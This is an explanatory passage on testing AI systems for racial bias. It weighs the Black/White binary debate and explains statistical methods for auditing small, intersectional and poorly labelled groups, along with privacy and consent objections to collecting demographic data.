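A Black/White test shows a serious gap in the loan model and almost none in the fraud model. Asian applicants fall between the other two groups on loans but far outside their range on fraud, so no single position on a Black-to-White scale describes how the bank treats them.

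Xu and Lee, in *The Marginalized "Model" Minority*, tested Kim's theory using the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Two dimensions described Americans' ratings of Asian, Black and White people better than a single ranking did, though some of the theory's predictions did not hold. Public attitudes are only indirect evidence about AI systems, but Törnberg found a comparable pattern in language models, which rated people with Arab names as more hireable but less warm than people with White names.

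Kim's theory is not a reason to pay less attention to Black people. Kim argues that White Americans praise Asian Americans by comparing them favourably with Black Americans. This makes Asian Americans "a foil or wedge" between the two groups, in the words of *Creating a new vision for Asian American empowerment and belonging* (INSIGHT Into Diversity, 2022). A test that compared only Asian and White applicants would miss that relationship.

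The binary also makes conflict between minorities hard to study. Alcoff writes that mostly Latino and African American looters destroyed 2,300 small Korean-owned businesses during the 1992 unrest in Los Angeles, and argues that White racism against Black people cannot fully explain what happened. Chang and Gotanda (2007) warn in *Afterword* that comparing more minorities with White people, one group at a time, does not solve this problem, because it never compares the minorities with one another. Those missing comparisons matter for AI because White people did not always have the highest selection rate in New York's hiring audits.

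### The defenders' arguments

Roy Brooks and Kirsten Widner answered the critics in *In Defense of the Black/White Binary* (2010). According to a summary by Delgado, who has criticised the binary, they deny that US civil rights law contains one. If it does, they argue, the unique history of Black Americans justifies it, and the law can extend protections developed for Black people to other groups, as it has done several times. Delgado and Perea object that this process requires other groups to present their injuries as similar to those of Black people, and that a court may overlook injuries that differ, such as discrimination over language.

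The historian John Hope Franklin made the historical case in 1997, as chair of President Clinton's commission on race. He argued that racism in North America developed first between Black and White people, after colonists brought slavery to Jamestown in 1619, and became the model for the treatment of everyone else. He wanted the commission to concentrate on Black people, as a first step towards understanding other groups. Angela Oh, a lawyer on the commission, objected that this approach could not explain events such as those in Los Angeles. Alcoff adds that slavery doesn't account for the rules that kept Chinese women from entering the country as wives, or for the forced assimilation of Native Americans.

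Leslie Espinoza and Angela Harris addressed the dispute in a joint 1997 article, each writing in her own voice. Harris described a position she called "Black exceptionalism", which holds that African Americans have had a unique and central role in American life since the nation's founding, so the binary "reflects an important truth". The strongest form of this position treats other groups' roles as "subsidiary" to the conflict between Black and White people. Harris also wrote that the binary wrongly makes other non-White people invisible, and that people seldom make the exceptionalist argument in mixed company, for the sake of solidarity. Later writers disagree about her own view. Delgado lists her among the binary's leading defenders but also describes the article as defending exceptionalism for the sake of argument, while Lasso (2005), in *Some Potential Casualties of Moving Beyond the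 Black/White Paradigm*, reads her as distancing herself from it.

Lasso, a Latino law professor with Black, White and Native American ancestry, defends the binary as a political tool. In 1969 a waiter in Texas told him that the restaurant did not serve "Negroes or Mexicans" but would serve him, because he was Panamanian. Lasso concluded that all non-White people should identify as Black, since "Black" stands for the denial of privileges that White people enjoy. That might unite a political movement, but in a dataset it would merge every non-White group and hide the differences that a fairness test is meant to detect, such as the waiter's different treatment of Mexicans and Panamanians.

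A more recent concern is that criticism of the binary can be anti-Black. *Moving beyond the binary?* (Howard, 2024) examines how anti-Black talk appears in scholars' calls to go beyond Black and White. *Anti-Black Bias and Allure of Whiteness* (2022) discusses a book by Tanya Katerí Hernández on anti-Black bias among Latinos. It recommends looking at race through a Black/non-Black lens, which brings out discrimination that people overlook when they assume only White people can be racist. This point concerns who discriminates, and it does not require researchers to pool everyone who isn't Black when measuring who suffers from an AI system's errors. Studying Afro-Latinos requires recording both race and ethnicity instead.

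Defenders and critics both object to broad group terms, and their objections matter for testing. Defenders say terms such as "people of color" blur anti-Black racism, and Perea says writers use "other people of color" to mention groups without examining their histories. Both objections apply to papers that report bias against "non-White" or "underrepresented" people and never name anti-Black racism. In the physics grades that Shafer and colleagues studied, the pooled comparison showed no inequity, although Black students had lower grades than White students.

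### What each argument supports

| Argument for the binary | The gap matters most | Always report it | It stands for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery and segregation make anti-Black racism distinct | Yes, for the country as a whole | Yes | No |
| Anti-Black racism was the model for other racism | Partly | Yes | Only if other groups' gaps follow the same pattern |
| Broad terms hide anti-Black racism | No | Yes | No |
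| Two large groups give precise results | No | Yes, where both are large | No |
| Earlier studies used the same groups | No | Yes | No |

The first two arguments conflict when defenders use them to support the third claim. The more distinct anti-Black racism is, the less measuring it can show about how anyone else is treated. Only the idea of a model or template could justify using one gap to represent all the others, and the evidence from AI systems is against it. GPT-4o-mini estimated similar salaries for Black and White applicants but higher ones for Arab and Asian applicants. In NIST's 2019 mugshot tests, American Indians had the most false matches, which the Black and White rates did not show.

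The template idea works better as a guide to where to look for unfairness. In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, a Black/White comparison exposed the flaw in using cost as a measure of need, which could harm any group with poor access to care. A gap between Black and White people can therefore show that a system is unfair, but finding no gap doesn't show that it is fair, because the rate for a third group could still be different. Chang and Gotanda similarly conclude that, in legal scholarship, a study of two groups is fine unless its author presents it as a full account of racism.

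Whether the Black/White gap matters most depends partly on how people measure importance. Suppose a lender's model wrongly turns down 10 per cent of creditworthy White applicants, 15 per cent of 2,000 creditworthy Black applicants and 30 per cent of 100 creditworthy Indigenous applicants. At the White rate, it would turn down 100 fewer Black applicants and 20 fewer Indigenous applicants. The Black/White gap therefore harms more people, but a creditworthy Indigenous applicant is more likely to be wrongly turned down.

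History is not a reason to put only one group first either. Alcoff criticises the binary, but regards colour as the most harmful basis for racism today and believes that African Americans and American Indians have a larger moral claim on the country than any other group. Ranking comparisons by historical injustice would therefore put an Indigenous/White comparison near the top, yet Indigenous people are among the groups that two-group tests most often leave out. Delgado, in *Derrick Bell's Toolkit*, warns that other minorities can make the same mistake as defenders of the binary when they put their own experience at the centre. By that standard, comparing only Hispanic and White people would be no improvement.

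### Precision and comparability

The statistical argument is strongest when a researcher has to pay for each record. A researcher with a budget for 2,000 people could recruit 1,000 from each of two groups or 400 from each of five. If error rates are near 20 per cent, the margin of error on the Black/White gap is about 3.5 percentage points in the first design and 5.5 in the second. A team that needs to detect a small Black/White gap has a good reason to choose the first.

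That reason doesn't apply when the data already exist. Deleting the Hispanic and Asian records from a file leaves the same number of Black and White people, so it doesn't make the estimate of the gap between them more precise. Making more comparisons does raise the chance of a false positive. One defensible way to deal with that is to name the Black/White gap as the main comparison before seeing the results, and then report the other groups as well.

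Another reason to report the gap is comparison with earlier studies. If researchers calculate it the same way each year, they can see whether systems are improving. But studies that use the words "Black" and "White" may not define the groups in the same way. In the 2020 census, 41.1 million people reported Black as their only race, and 46.9 million reported it alone or with another race. Two studies could also differ on whether Black Hispanic people count as Black. Researchers therefore need to publish how they defined each group along with the result.

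A rule to always include the Black/White comparison would be too strong in a few settings. A clinic on a reservation may have so few Black patients that a Black/White figure from its records would be mostly noise. Outside the United States, the two labels may not match the groups that matter. For a system widely used across the United States, it is hard to think of a good reason to leave the comparison out.

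### Should researchers use racial categories at all?

Some scholars object to sorting people by race at all, whether into two groups or six. Robinson (2000), in *The Shifting Race-Consciousness Matrix and the Multiracial Category Movement*, argues that race begins as an idea in people's minds, and that thinking in racial terms reinforces the belief that race is real and unchangeable. Robinson welcomed the campaign for a multiracial category as a way to weaken that belief. Brunsma and Rockquemore, in *What Does "Black" Mean?*, question whether "black" is still a valid unit of analysis, given how much the lives of many people of colour have changed.

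The view resembles the legal principle of anti-classification, which holds that the law should not sort people by race, even for good purposes. The Census Bureau used similar reasoning in September 2026 when it proposed dropping race from the 2030 census form, partly on the grounds that the count should be colourblind. The rival anti-subordination principle allows officials to consider race in some circumstances to reduce a group's disadvantage.

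Supporters of testing can reply that measuring race is different from acting on it. A lender can keep race out of its decisions while an auditor uses it to check the results, and the check doesn't change how any applicant is treated. Opponents can fairly answer that the auditor must still assign people to groups, sometimes wrongly or against their wishes. They can also answer that a developer who finds a gap between groups may close it by setting a different cut-off for each, which does treat people differently by race.

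A researcher could avoid racial categories by testing for particular causes of unfairness. For example, an auditor could require that a hiring model give a résumé the same score whatever name appears on it, without deciding which race any name suggests. This test works for bias that a name triggers directly, but it would not have found the fault in the hospital algorithm, which did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' racial labels to find it. Someone can still think all racial categories are too harmful to use, but has to accept that some faults of this kind will be much harder to find without them.

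## How can a fairness test cover small and overlapping groups?

A researcher who tests more than two groups soon finds that some contain too few people. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Researchers can report their results more carefully, collect more records, borrow information from other groups, or use software to search for groups with high error rates. These methods help with many groups that researchers now drop or merge, but none gives a useful answer about a group with almost no records.

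Testing race and sex separately keeps the groups larger but can hide errors where race and sex overlap. Suppose a test includes equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and the model has the error rates below.

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| White | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Black and White together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

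The model makes three times as many errors about Black women as about Black men, even though comparing results by race alone or by sex alone shows no gap. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for discrimination against Black women that neither race nor sex alone explains. Fairness researchers call groups such as Black women or older Hispanic men intersectional groups.

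### Stating who is in the test

The easiest improvement is to publish each group's definition and size, the people the researcher excluded, and the rule for classifying multiracial people. Each group's size should count only the people who could suffer the error being measured.

Mickel turned this advice into a questionnaire called CIRCSheets, which the makers of a dataset or model fill in. It covers five subjects:

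- the categories and the reasons for choosing them
- who assigned people to them, and on what evidence
- the country or setting they were designed for
- the treatment of multiracial people and of multiracial ethnic groups such as Latinos
- the backgrounds of the people who built the dataset, and whom they consulted

Mickel fills out the questionnaire for the COMPAS data, whose racial labels are of unknown origin, and answers many questions with "unclear". Mickel concludes that Middle Eastern and North African defendants are probably in the White category and Pacific Islanders under "Other". A questionnaire can't recover information that nobody recorded, and Mickel warns that it will be less useful if developers treat it as one more checklist.

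Mickel also used the COMPAS data to show why the make-up of a broad category matters. Labels such as "non-White" can cover different people in different datasets, so Mickel trained the same simple model on six mixtures of defendants and tested each version on the same people. Race was not an input to the model.

| Defendants in the training data | Accuracy, everyone | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, Hispanic | Accuracy, Hispanic |
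|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six categories | 67.8% | 39.7% | 22.8% | 61.8% |
| Black, White | 67.9% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 62.7% |
| White, Hispanic, Other | 68.0% | 35.1% | 15.8% | 62.7% |
| White, Hispanic | 67.7% | 34.8% | 15.8% | 62.7% |
| Black, Hispanic, Other | 67.4% | 41.3% | 21.1% | 64.7% |
| Black, Hispanic | 67.4% | 41.6% | 21.1% | 64.7% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the false positive rate for Black defendants varied by almost 7 percentage points. The Hispanic results are weaker evidence because the published percentages fit a test set with 102 Hispanic defendants, where the difference between 61.8 and 64.7 per cent is three people. All six versions were 100 per cent accurate for Asian and Native American defendants, but this is also weak evidence, because the whole file has only 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants and the test used only part of it.

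The label "Other" needs the same care. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of handling people with this label when training models on Californian census records: keeping them as a separate group, moving each person into the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and leaving them out. Keeping them separate often gave the most accurate predictions about their employment, but moving them sometimes worked better for predicting their income. The researchers advise extreme caution about reassigning anyone's race.

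### Collecting and combining records

Oversampling means deliberately collecting more records from a small group than a random sample would include. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of a hospital's patients. A random sample of 10,000 patients would include about 100 of them, and an error rate near 20 per cent for the group would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the researcher samples 1,000 people from the group and 9,000 others, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. To calculate the rate for the whole hospital, the researcher gives each of the 1,000 a weight of 0.1 and everyone else a weight of 1.1, which returns the group to its true share.

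The method costs money and puts a greater burden on people in small communities. Researchers also have to identify the group's members before sampling, which is hard to do for Middle Eastern and North African patients if the hospital's records list them as White.

Developers often give a small group's records extra weight in training or generate artificial ones, but neither is a substitute for records from more real people. If a test used 100 copies of ten people's records and counted each copy as a new person, the calculated margin of error would be one-tenth of its true size. Wang and colleagues also object on moral grounds to artificial photographs of faces from underrepresented groups, and think some of these images resemble blackface.

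Researchers can also combine records from several places or years. If ten hospitals each have 20 patients from a given group who need care, and a model misses a quarter of them, the margin of error is 19 percentage points for one hospital's estimate and 6 for the combined estimate. *SureMap* (2024) adapts this approach for organisations that have bought the same model. Each organisation tests the model on its own data and improves its estimates with summary statistics from the others or from the developer, so none of them has to share individual records.

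A rate that combines places can hide differences between them, just as a merged category hides differences between groups. Combining years causes similar problems, because developers update their models and agencies change their racial categories.

### Partial pooling

When no more records are available, a researcher can use results from other groups to steady a small group's estimate. Partial pooling moves each group's observed rate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the observed rate is less certain. One common version is

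estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (observed rate − average)

Here σ² is the variance of the group's observed rate due to chance, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. Suppose a model misses 20 per cent of patients on average, and the true rates of different groups typically lie about 5 points from that average, so τ² is 0.0025. In one group it misses 8 of 16 patients. For this group, σ² is about 0.2 × 0.8 / 16, or 0.01, and the fraction in the formula is 0.2. The estimate is 20 + 0.2 × 30, or 26 per cent, instead of the observed 50. If the model had missed 800 of 1,600 patients, the estimate would be about 49 per cent.

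Herlihy and colleagues tested this method and two related ones on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 from nearly 74,000 admissions and compared each sample's estimates with the figures for the full set. All three methods were substantially more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for groups of 25 people or fewer. The team's own method also uses the traits that groups share, so an estimate for older Hispanic women draws on results for other women, other Hispanic people and other older people. Its confidence intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

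An earlier study, *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), found that a similar model was the only one to beat the raw rates on every dataset, though it was not the best on any of them.

Partial pooling can, however, hide the harm a researcher is looking for. If the model really does miss half the patients in the group of 16, the estimate of 26 per cent is far too low. The formula attributes an unusual result in a small group mostly to luck, which is right for most groups but wrong for a small group that a system treats unusually badly. If researchers publish the observed rate and the group's size beside the pooled estimate, readers can see how much the formula adjusted the rate.

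Whether data from one group help a model make predictions about another depends on the task. Wang and colleagues trained models on one group at a time and tested them all on Black women. The training group made little difference for predicting income. For predicting long commutes, the model trained on Black women had an AUC of 67 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the model trained on White men. Even the best mixture of data from Black men and White women appeared to work less well than data from Black women, though the results were noisy.

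Partial pooling also can't separate people whom a researcher has already merged into one category. Herlihy and colleagues had 32 groups but only four racial categories: African American, Hispanic, white and "other". They detected no differences in the false negative rate between the groups, but concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the model works equally well for everyone.

### A COVID-19 model and borrowed data

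Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, went further and borrowed data from patients whom the model had never assessed. They studied a risk model that a large health system in the American Midwest used during the pandemic to help decide whom to move to a dedicated COVID-19 hospital. Their evaluation data covered 3,649 patients, about 55 of whom (1.5 per cent) were American Indian or Alaska Native. In earlier work they had been able to report results only for White patients, Black patients and "all other races".

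A transfer could prevent the bad outcome that the model had predicted, so the team measured errors against what would have happened without one. They then rewrote each group's false negative rate as

overall rate × (group's share of missed patients) / (group's share of all patients who would have had the outcome)

If the model misses 40 per cent of the patients it should find, and Asian patients are 6 per cent of those it misses but 4 per cent of those it should find, then their miss rate is 40 × 6/4, or 60 per cent. Writing the rate this way lets the researchers estimate the denominator from everyone's records. This requires knowing how likely a patient with given medical characteristics is to belong to each group. Outside data can help even if they contain no risk scores or outcomes, so the team added 8,449 other patients from the same health system.

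The outside data had little effect. The method gives them a weight from 0 to 1, based on how well they predict group membership in the main data, and the weight was only 0.004. The new formula helped more, making the estimate for Black patients much more precise, even though the model missed only 11 of them in the records used to calculate the rate. For American Indian patients, the older method gave an implausible false negative rate of 100 per cent and no confidence interval. The new method gave a more reasonable estimate, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 100 per cent.

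The improvement depends on the assumption that a patient's race adds no information about the outcome once the patient's medical characteristics are known. The method still worked in the team's simulations when this assumption was false, but in a real hospital, unrecorded differences in care could make it false. The study also grouped 14 Pacific Islander patients with Asian patients and excluded anyone who had marked two or more races or "other". The researchers reported these choices, so readers know whom the results describe.

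### Methods that search for groups

The methods so far require a researcher to choose the groups first. Multicalibration instead covers a very large set of overlapping groups at once. It requires that, for every group in the set and every score v,

P(Y = 1 | score = v, person in the group) ≈ v

If a model predicts a 30 per cent risk of needing hospital care, about 30 per cent of the people with that score in every group should need it. Suppose this is true overall, but 45 per cent of Filipino women with that score need care. The training program raises their scores by 15 percentage points, then corrects other groups with large errors until every error is below a chosen limit. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the outcomes on average, so the process eventually stops.

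The set of groups can include every combination of race, sex, age and neighbourhood, which no one could check by hand. But the program can build groups only from characteristics in the data, and if a group has few people, the program may correct for patterns that are only chance. As in the COMPAS dispute, scores that mean the same thing for every group can still produce unequal error rates.

Automated subgroup discovery needs no demographic labels. Software groups records by computed similarity, and researchers then compare the model's errors between the groups. Demographic labels are often missing in medicine. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found race or ethnicity information for fewer than 4 per cent of the AI medical devices approved in the United States.

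The team trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a set of 223,228 chest X-rays, and tested it on about 22,000 of them. Accuracy ranged from 80 to 94 per cent among 17 ordinary groups, defined by traits such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray. The software found 15 clusters, where accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 per cent. In one cluster, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10 per cent of enlarged hearts. A hospital could send such patients' X-rays to a specialist without waiting to learn why the model performs poorly on them.

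The range is wider partly because the software grouped X-rays by the model's predictions as well as by their appearance. In the least accurate cluster, the model had labelled almost every heart as enlarged. Any cluster of mostly positive predictions will contain many false positives and few false negatives, however good the model is. Without that cluster, the lowest accuracy is 76 per cent, not far below the lowest for the ordinary groups.

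The team also learned little about race from the discovered clusters. Several had no explanation in the records, and Pacific Islander was the only racial or ethnic label significantly associated with any cluster. The model's accuracy on that cluster was 76 per cent, but the cluster also contained many patients with pacemakers. When the team retrained the model to do better on it, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on enlarged and normal hearts) rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent on the 200 test images with pacemaker labels. Discovering clusters can therefore help developers find a fault that nobody thought to look for, but it can't confirm that a system treats Pacific Islanders fairly.

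### False alarms from many comparisons

The more groups a researcher tests, the more likely it is that chance alone will make at least one look badly treated. Suppose a system treats 32 groups identically, and the researcher tests each at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or 81 per cent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 32 groups, a result counts only if its p-value is below about 0.0016. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, but a researcher needs about 2.6 times as many people to establish the same gap, and they are hardest to find in small groups.

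The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/32, the second with 2 × 0.05/32 and so on, and finds the last one that is below its limit. The researcher then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results, while Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore suits a first search whose results someone will check later. Bissoto and colleagues used Bonferroni for differences in performance and Benjamini–Hochberg to find which characteristics went with which cluster.

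Overlapping groups share members, so their results tend to rise and fall together, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) account for this with the bootstrap. They draw new samples from the existing data many times and recalculate every group's gap each time. The spread of the largest errors shows how wide the margins must be to hold for all the groups at once. The method can flag groups that a model serves badly and certify those it serves adequately.

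A test can also go wrong by treating an uncertain gap as no gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. If a gap is 12 points with a confidence interval from 3 to 21, the score is 3. If the interval runs from −4 to 28, the score is 0. This is a sensible way to stop developers from making a model less accurate to "fix" random differences. But a group with ten people will almost always score 0, so a report that averages these scores could make a system look fairer by including more tiny groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly warns against metrics that "lower the fairness bar" to make estimation possible.

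A report should therefore separate "no gap" from "too few people to tell". *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) argues that developers should consider the setting and the strength of the evidence when deciding whether to correct the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing.

### Objections to collecting the data

All of these methods work better with more detailed data, and some people have good reasons not to provide it. Andrus and Villeneuve describe the risks in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), while accepting that such data can expose discrimination.

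Privacy is the most familiar concern. Someone who obtains a file of racial labels can use it to discriminate, and removing names may not protect people with an unusual combination of characteristics. Engineers can keep the labels encrypted while calculating error rates from them, or add random noise to the results to hide whether a particular person is in the data. Noise distorts results most for small groups. Adding or subtracting five errors could move a rate of 10 out of 40 from 25 per cent to 38 or 13 per cent, but would hardly change a rate of 1,000 out of 4,000.

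Encryption also doesn't stop the organisation in charge from finding new uses for the data. In 2019 the US government introduced PATTERN, a tool that used demographic and criminal records to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 the government told the Bureau of Prisons to use it in deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although nobody had collected the data for that purpose. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend setting clear limits on use in advance, telling people what the data achieved, and asking whether they still agree to its use.

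Using categories can also reinforce them. If a company sorts its customers by race to test for bias and later to choose what they see, its staff may come to treat the differences between groups as natural, and customers may start to think of themselves in terms of the labels. The main response is to let people describe themselves, choose more than one group and change their answers later. Self-identification usually gives the most accurate labels but also the most missing data, because many people don't answer unless they have a reason to.

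Some people would rather not be counted. Andrus and Villeneuve note that governments and companies have often subjected disadvantaged communities to intrusive data collection in the name of helping them, and they consider it reasonable for members of these communities to withhold information. After news that the dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with other companies, far fewer users disclosed it. In a fairness test, the people who answer may therefore differ from those who don't, and no statistical correction can fully make up for that.

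Staying uncounted has risks too. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* lists hidden discrimination and invisibility to important institutions among them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many state and local agencies left race out of their records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

Community control is meant to provide the benefits of counting without giving companies the data. In a data cooperative, members pool their records and decide together who may use them. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the records for them. Either could choose its own categories and decide which errors matter most, as advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty propose for tribes. Community control also addresses another of Andrus and Villeneuve's worries, that a company holding the data can choose whichever definition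 of fairness its system already meets.

Few companies are likely to accept this control without pressure from regulators or the public. Poorer people may also join mainly because they need the payment. Members' data can expose people who never joined, since a model that learns the habits of some undocumented immigrants can help officials find others. Because of these risks, a community may still refuse to supply labels. Researchers can then interview its members about how a system treats them, which can reveal a problem but not measure an error rate.
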